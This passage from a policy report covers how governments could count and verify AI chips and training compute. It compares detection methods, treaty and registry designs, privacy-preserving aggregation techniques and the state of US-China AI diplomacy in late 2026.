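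Purchase records are more specific because they name the product. Besides comparing customs figures, a government can look for payments for chips, servers and cooling equipment. The MIRI report recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden buildings, because few factories make the chips and because training runs can be split across sites, so even a site with a few thousand chips may matter.

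Customer checks by compute providers cover only rented chips. Providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reached, say, half of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

At declared sites, inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers, then monitor the entrances so that chips don't leave unrecorded. They can also check how much power the site draws. If a site declares 20,000 H100s but draws 40 megawatts before cooling instead of the expected 26, the extra 14 could supply about 11,000 more H100s or a large number of ordinary computers, so inspectors would have reason to investigate.

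A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method needs a secret key inside each chip that nobody can extract, and it is uncertain whether existing chips protect their keys well enough.

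Staff may know about things that no instrument would detect. If each of 200 people who knew of a hidden cluster had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently and that reporting is reasonably safe. In a country that punishes informants severely, the chance per person could be close to zero.

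### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers. Three use equipment: security features inside the AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. If fully built, each layer would cover every task, from testing declared runs to finding hidden clusters. States could therefore combine several layers so that the system would still work if one failed.

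Checking declared figures and finding undeclared compute can't replace each other. A government with something to hide would use whichever form of cheating was least likely to be discovered, so the whole system is about as strong as the weaker task, much like Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule for public goods. If inspectors have a 90% chance of spotting a false figure but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the system has about a 30% chance of catching that government, and raising the 90% to 99% would not change that. Adding a second, independent method with a 30% chance of finding hidden clusters would raise the system's chance to 51%.

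The gain depends on the layers being independent, and Baker and colleagues claim only that they largely are. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on the same employees, so a loyal or frightened workforce would weaken both. Network devices and sensors may share suppliers and inspectors.

The layers that use people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, and Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. The equipment needs more preparation. Baker and colleagues describe the security features in today's AI chips as unlikely to be robust, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. States could instead add separate devices to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce such devices in as little as several months, but they leave open how much it would cost to install them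 widely and how long it would take. The MIRI report allows two to five years for a more elaborate device, a secure processor beside the chip in a tamper-proof case. The three reports aren't fully independent, because Miles Brundage co-wrote the RAND and Oxford papers and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford and MIRI ones.

### What exists and what treaties would need

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for readiness and for usefulness in different settings. The mechanisms a treaty most needs are generally the least mature, including meters inside chips that count FLOP, re-runnable training records and secure processors that check a chip's work. A regulator supervising companies at home can manage with billing data and customer checks, which are available or nearly so. The ratings are one author's reading of the literature, but the other reports agree on the main point.

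Physical inspection and rough power monitoring are ready now, and the survey rates both as highly useful for treaties. Chip registers are nearly ready. States could therefore agree to count chips first and leave measuring what the chips do to a later agreement.

A meter inside the chip would help a register of training runs most, because it would replace estimates of utilisation with a count. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. They might serve a regulator dealing with cooperative companies. According to an estimate cited in the survey, a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. If work had begun when the survey appeared, the meters would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. Requiring such features is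 possible because there are few advanced chip factories, and the survey's author expects that to remain true until somewhere between 2032 and 2036.

Few of these ideas have been tested in practice. In a pilot that Baker and colleagues mention, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the privacy software group OpenMined to run confidential safety tests using security features in existing chips. The pilot tested how a model behaved, not how much compute went into it. As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured the two most detailed designs for metering chips or tested them against physical attack.

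### What one government can check abroad

Some methods work without the other country's consent, and others need its officials to open doors or hand over records.

| Method | Can one government use it alone on chips abroad? |
|---|---|
| Comparing chip and model estimates | Yes, if the developer is based in its territory or sells there |
| Billing records and customer checks | Only for providers under its own law |
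| Electricity records | Rarely, because they belong to foreign utilities and site owners |
| Re-running a training record | Only if it can oblige the developer to hand one over; rivals would need an agreement |
| Satellite and infrared images | Yes |
| Purchase records | Partly: sales by its own companies, but not resales between foreigners |
| Chip location checks | Partly: the country where the designer is based could require them before export |
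| Whistleblowers | Partly: it can receive reports from abroad but can't protect people there |
| Intelligence work | Yes, though other states may find the results hard to confirm |
| Staff interviews, site inspections, sensors and network devices | No |

Unilateral methods, which a state can use alone, mostly show that something exists, such as a building, a shipment or a payment. They help most with finding undeclared clusters, especially large ones. Harack and colleagues expect these methods to reveal the broad outline of another state's computing, but not to reliably reveal the details of every job.

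A single government can do much of the checking of declared runs if it has power over the developer or the compute provider. No foreign government has that power over a Chinese laboratory that trains on Chinese chips and sells only in China. Foreign inspectors would need China's agreement to check that laboratory's declared figure or to confirm that its chips did no undeclared work, and China would presumably want the same access in return.

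## Who would keep a global register and who could read it

Even if the United States and China opened their data centres to each other's inspectors, someone would still have to hold the figures, add them to everyone else's and decide who could see them. That keeper would need the legal power to obtain entries, and the countries with the most chips would have to trust it with their secrets. It could be a new international agency or a treaty body run by the two largest chip holders. Governments could also link their national registers, leave the work to the country that controls chip exports, or rely on a private organisation.

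### An agency open to every country

In the consortium that CFG proposed in 2024, owners of large clusters in member states would report directly to a Global Compute Registry. They would report their customers' identities and the type of use, such as training a general model. The members would govern the body together, and CFG suggests recruiting members through the G20, which includes China and India.

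The best argument for this plan is that it requires little of governments. A country that wants to invest heavily in AI, as CFG notes France does, could join without accepting any limit on training. The consortium's yearly world total would quickly go out of date, because the stock of chips grows about 2.6-fold a year. The plan's main weakness is that it has no penalty for countries that stay out or owners that file false reports. CFG leaves any control over access to compute to a possible later organisation.

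Belfield proposes a way to pressure countries that stay out. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its AI regulation, so any country that wanted chips would have a reason to keep good records. Belfield thinks this would be easier than controlling nuclear technology because fewer companies are involved. Each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

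Critics of the comparison with the IAEA object that AI is software, which nobody can count like uranium. Belfield replies that the finished model may be intangible, but training it takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. That reply is convincing for a register of chips but weaker for a register of training runs, because the computing operations in a run leave nothing behind to count.

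The threat of losing chips would have little effect on China, which already can't buy the best ones. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling China its H200, the most advanced chip it had a licence to sell there. China still has something to lose, because Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. But China would gain little by joining unless the US also relaxed its export controls. Belfield expects the new institutions to take years or decades to build. They would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes whose members in 2024 were ten countries and the EU, but not China.

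### A treaty body run by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that gives China a central role from the start. The US and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's notification threshold, and required approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The aim is to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to do it safely.

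The treaty would require a chip register in which members declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed that threshold. The US executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold for clusters about 6,300 times as high.

Each member would file its register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. An entry would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they were connected. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay in the register until that body had certified their destruction. These rules settle several questions that CFG and Belfield leave open, including what happens to chips in transit and when a country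 may delete an entry.

The US and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would appoint the technical body's director. Either country could veto the body's decisions. The director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council's members would pay for the whole organisation.

The strongest argument for this design is that its two leading members, the United States and China, host about 82% of the compute supplied since 2022, according to Epoch AI's customs estimates. Neither would have to trust a neutral agency, because each would see the declared training runs and carry out its own checks. But every other country would give detailed records to a body that those two controlled. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because of American and Chinese influence, and mention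 sanctions for those that don't.

Low thresholds are also hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Missing one cluster of 100 would hardly affect a world total, but missing 10,000 of them would leave out a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of a stock of 20 million.

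Taiwan poses another problem, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but would have difficulty signing a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the US. A similar arrangement could bring Taiwanese chip factories into the register, and any other organization keeping a global register would need one too.

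Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for the full treaty, and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A chip register could be an early stage. Governments could then adopt the register without committing to a halt, although some would suspect that it was meant to lead to one.

### Linked national registers

Governments could also keep their own registers and connect them through a small central office, which would set the format, issue identifiers and match entries, much as the Kyoto Protocol's log did for carbon units. The office would not need to know where a data centre was or who used it. Each government would collect entries under its own laws and would not have to send a complete file abroad.

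This is the cheapest way to get a total from official records, and governments could begin with a few willing countries. They could start with the OECD's reporting framework, a questionnaire through which companies describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Version 2.0, published in May 2026, has no compute total, so the OECD would have to add questions about chips held on a fixed date and FLOP used per training run. Companies fill in the questionnaire voluntarily, and China is not a member of the OECD, so the framework could provide a common format more easily than a complete set of entries.

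The main weakness is that the central office could only add up what governments sent it. If a government sent a false but consistent register, the office would have no power to check whether it was true. The US, where most of the chips are, has no federal register to link, and New York's and California's records contain no compute figures.

The central body could partly remedy this by checking each country's record-keeping. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify countries' regulation, as international bodies do for aviation and shipping. An agency modelled on the IAEA would instead inspect companies and sites itself. Auditing sixty national registers would take far fewer staff than auditing thousands of data centres, but it would find fewer false entries, since companies can submit false information even to a well-run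 register.

### The country that controls chip exports

The US can already demand records from the companies that design most of the world's AI chips. Its November 2026 rule requires monthly reports on some shipments to five countries, and Congress is close to adding a much broader requirement. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect prohibited users have obtained them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

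The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip sales and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, became the last of the leading lawmakers to agree to include all three in the final version, Eastland reported. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

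Eastland describes the bill's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, under rules set by the Commerce Department, so the bill might not put a tracking device in every chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) shows that the text a House committee passed in March accepts periodic on-site audits and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for periodic audits by moving chips they shouldn't have. Surprise visits would prevent this, and would also stop owners who had sold chips illegally from borrowing some for the day of the count.

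Nvidia has begun to build part of the system itself, although an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for audits by the US government. Nvidia would therefore be the first holder of the record.

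Even a complete record of exported chips would cover only a small share of the world's compute. The committee's text covers only chips going to or moving within foreign countries, so it leaves out the 72% of recent compute that Epoch AI places in the US. Washington already keeps the most advanced chips out of China, which has about 10%. Other countries have about 18%, and the record would at first include only their newly delivered chips and older ones that changed hands. If the stock in those countries grew 2.6-fold in the first year, new chips would make up about 62% of it, and the American record would cover roughly 11% of the world's compute. Congress could add domestic owners to the record, but the bill is meant to catch smugglers.

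The other weakness is that Beijing would never rely on an American record made to keep chips out of China. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule. Chinese factories would also have no reason to report their output to Washington. The record would change with American policy too. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested the US could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, and the definition of a chip worth tracking could also change.

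### A non-profit register or an independent estimate

A private non-profit could keep a voluntary register of chip serial numbers and sales without waiting for a treaty, but nobody would have to take part.

In one design for such a register, the manufacturer pays the non-profit a deposit of 5% of the chip's price, and whoever is the registered owner gets the money back over five years. On a $30,000 chip the deposit is $1,500, returned at $300 a year. A company that bought 10,000 chips would have $15 million at stake, enough to pay for careful bookkeeping. The deposit would do little to stop smuggling, because a chip that sells for twice its normal price on the black market earns the seller up to $30,000 extra. Manufacturers would also have to agree to collect the deposit, and without a law, those that did would have to charge more than competitors that refused.

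Epoch AI already provides a world total without a register, using the methods described earlier. It needs no government's permission and covers countries that would never join a treaty. It also publishes how it reaches its figures, so anyone in Washington or Beijing can check the arithmetic. But it has to rely on what companies, customs offices and journalists disclose. If Nvidia stopped breaking down its revenue, the estimates would get worse, and Epoch could do nothing about it.

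| Keeper | Legal access to entries | Trust in Washington and Beijing | Security of the data | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency (CFG, Belfield) | Only in member states; Belfield adds the threat of losing chip imports | Low in Washington while Trump opposes global rules; uncertain in Beijing | One central file, attractive to spies | High if it employs inspectors | Years or decades |
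| Treaty body (Scher and colleagues) | Strong in member states, with inspections | Each has a veto, but neither government supports such a treaty | Both rivals can see declared runs | Very high, paid by the council's members | 120 days once a treaty is in force |
| Linked national registers | Strong at home, none in countries without a register | Each trusts its own records but may doubt the other's | A leak exposes one country's file | Low for the central office; each country pays for its own register | Fairly quick where registers exist, but the US has no federal one |
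| US export-control records | Strong over American chipmakers, weak over Chinese ones | High in Washington, very low in Beijing | Depends on one government and on Nvidia's software | Mostly paid by chipmakers and buyers | Perhaps a year after the bill passes |
| Non-profit register or estimates | None | Moderate in both for published estimates; low for a file of serial numbers | Estimates contain few secrets; a register would contain many | Low | Estimates exist now |

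Linked registers, with independent estimates filling the gaps, look most practical if the world total can be wrong by several per cent. Washington and Beijing wouldn't have to hand over their full files, and the estimates would provide a check that neither government controls. A ban on large training runs needs something closer to the treaty body, because linked registers can't show that a government has reported everything.

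### What an entry reveals

A chip register with exact addresses would help an enemy choose targets, because it would list valuable buildings and what was in them. The draft treaty accepts this risk and even presents it as an advantage. It would gather clusters in known places partly so that other countries could disable them if a government broke the treaty and raced to build a dangerous system.

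Rivals have shared such information before. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START I treaty, under which the US and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons in a classified agreement. Epoch AI has already described dozens of large AI data centres from public information, so their locations are less sensitive than which chips they contain, how the chips are connected and who uses them. The connections show whether a site was built to train one large model or to serve many customers.

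Competitors would learn different things from a run register. If an entry listed 20,000 H100s, 90 days and 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a reader could work out that the developer had reached 60% of the chips' rated speed, the top of the usual range. A rival that reached only 30% would learn that better engineering could halve its costs. An entry filed before training began would also reveal a new model months before its release.

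The treaty body would see much more than that. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show its staff all their training code and data, and inspectors from both the US and China would have to approve each run in writing at the site. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices and requires a log of who has looked at what. These rules would stop copying, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas. CFG's registry would hold less technical detail, but it would list each compute provider's customers, which competing providers would like to see.

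### Getting a total without opening the files

The simplest way to protect individual entries is to publish only totals, but a total can reveal an entry when few owners contribute to it. Suppose a country has only two owners and publishes a stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents. An owner with 300,000 can subtract its own chips and learn that its competitor has 200,000. National statistics offices face the same problem when one company dominates an industry, and they often withhold the figure or merge it with another. A register could publish totals for groups of countries, or round them, but national shares would then be less exact.

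Some countries might refuse to give a central office even their national total, but they could still add their figures together privately. Suppose X has 6 million H100-equivalents, Y has 3 million and Z has 1 million. X picks a random number, say 40 million, adds its 6 million and sends Y the result, 46 million. Y adds its own stock and sends Z 49 million. Z adds its stock and returns 50 million to X, which subtracts the 40 million and announces a total of 10 million. The random number hides X's stock from Y, and Z sees X's stock only combined with Y's, so neither can work it out alone.

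This simple version fails if X and Z share what they know, because the difference between 46 and 49 million is Y's stock. Stronger versions split each country's figure into several random pieces, so that more countries would have to conspire to work it out. But no method can hide the figures when only two countries take part, since each can subtract its own from the total. If only the United States and China took part, each would learn exactly what the other had declared. Private addition also doesn't test whether the declared figures are true.

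Sealed entries help with that. A government writes down each site's details, adds a random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and hands over only a cryptographic commitment to the entry, like the ones proposed for the neutral data centre. Under an agreement, the other side could choose a few entries to open and inspect. As with segments of a training record, a small random sample would probably expose a country that had falsified many entries, and the unopened ones would stay secret. However, nobody can add up sealed entries without opening them or combining them with a method like the private addition above.

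Serial numbers need a third technique, since a matching office needs to know only whether the same chip appears twice. Two registers can each scramble their own list with a secret key, exchange lists, and scramble the list they receive with their own key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so a chip on both lists ends up with the same doubly scrambled code. Neither side can read the serial numbers that don't match. Simple codes without secret keys wouldn't hide the numbers, because manufacturers issue them in regular patterns and a rival could compute the code for every likely number and look for matches. Each side still learns the length of the other's list, and therefore the size of its stock, unless both add an undisclosed number of dummy entries.

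A global register could combine these methods. The public would see rounded totals, the matching office would see scrambled serial numbers, and inspectors would open a few sealed entries. Companies would have less to fear from a leak, but the people running the system could not read most of it, so ordinary mistakes would be harder to find.

### Who could demand a correction

In the example of countries P, Q and R, Q failed to record a shipment of chips to R. Any keeper with Q's and R's records could notice the mismatch, but keepers differ in what they could do about it.

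- Under the draft treaty, Q would have needed approval before moving the chips, and the technical body could have sent someone to watch the transfer.
- A matching office could refuse to complete R's entry until Q had answered, but it couldn't make Q answer.
- The US could ask the chipmaker and refuse future licences to buyers in Q. It would have little influence if the chips were Chinese.
- A non-profit could publish the discrepancy and hope that the embarrassment worked.

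The draft treaty's Executive Council approves short-notice "challenge inspections", and its decisions generally need consensus. Unless the treaty made an exception, the US or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, even if a third country suspected it of making a false entry.

Companies also need a way to correct their own entries. A compute provider whose entry wrongly showed thousands of missing chips could damage its reputation and lose customers or export licences. Owners should be able to see their own records, even when nobody else outside the government can, so that they can dispute errors. When the keeper corrects a figure, it should preserve the old one with its date. After Epoch AI corrected its double count of Oracle's chips, a government that had calculated its share from the earlier total would have needed to know why the share had changed.

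### Where politics stood in late 2026

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither quoted passage mentions chips, training runs or compute.

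The incident channel would need some of the same foundations as a register. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A compute register would need all of this, plus common units and regular entries, so running the channel could give both governments useful practice. But the channel would carry reports of rare emergencies, and a country may be more willing to admit one accident than to disclose its whole stock of chips.

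Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists his aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel. After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

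EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same trip, Trump opposed international regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's position leaves more room for a joint register, but a call for coordination commits China to little, and he made no public offer to disclose its compute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the meeting, and China was threatening to retaliate against the new American chip rules. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had already suggested that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow.

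Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in the meantime, the United States will start building a record of chips abroad while still discussing AI safety with China. China will probably see that record as part of the chip dispute, which would make it a poor starting point for a shared register.

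Other initiatives that autumn did not include a count of compute. The accord that large American AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it can't oblige them to file figures. In October a group of scientists published a letter calling for an international registry of AI incidents. The registry would record what went wrong with a model, and an entry could include the identifier of the model's training run. It would not list models that had caused no incidents, or the compute used to train them.
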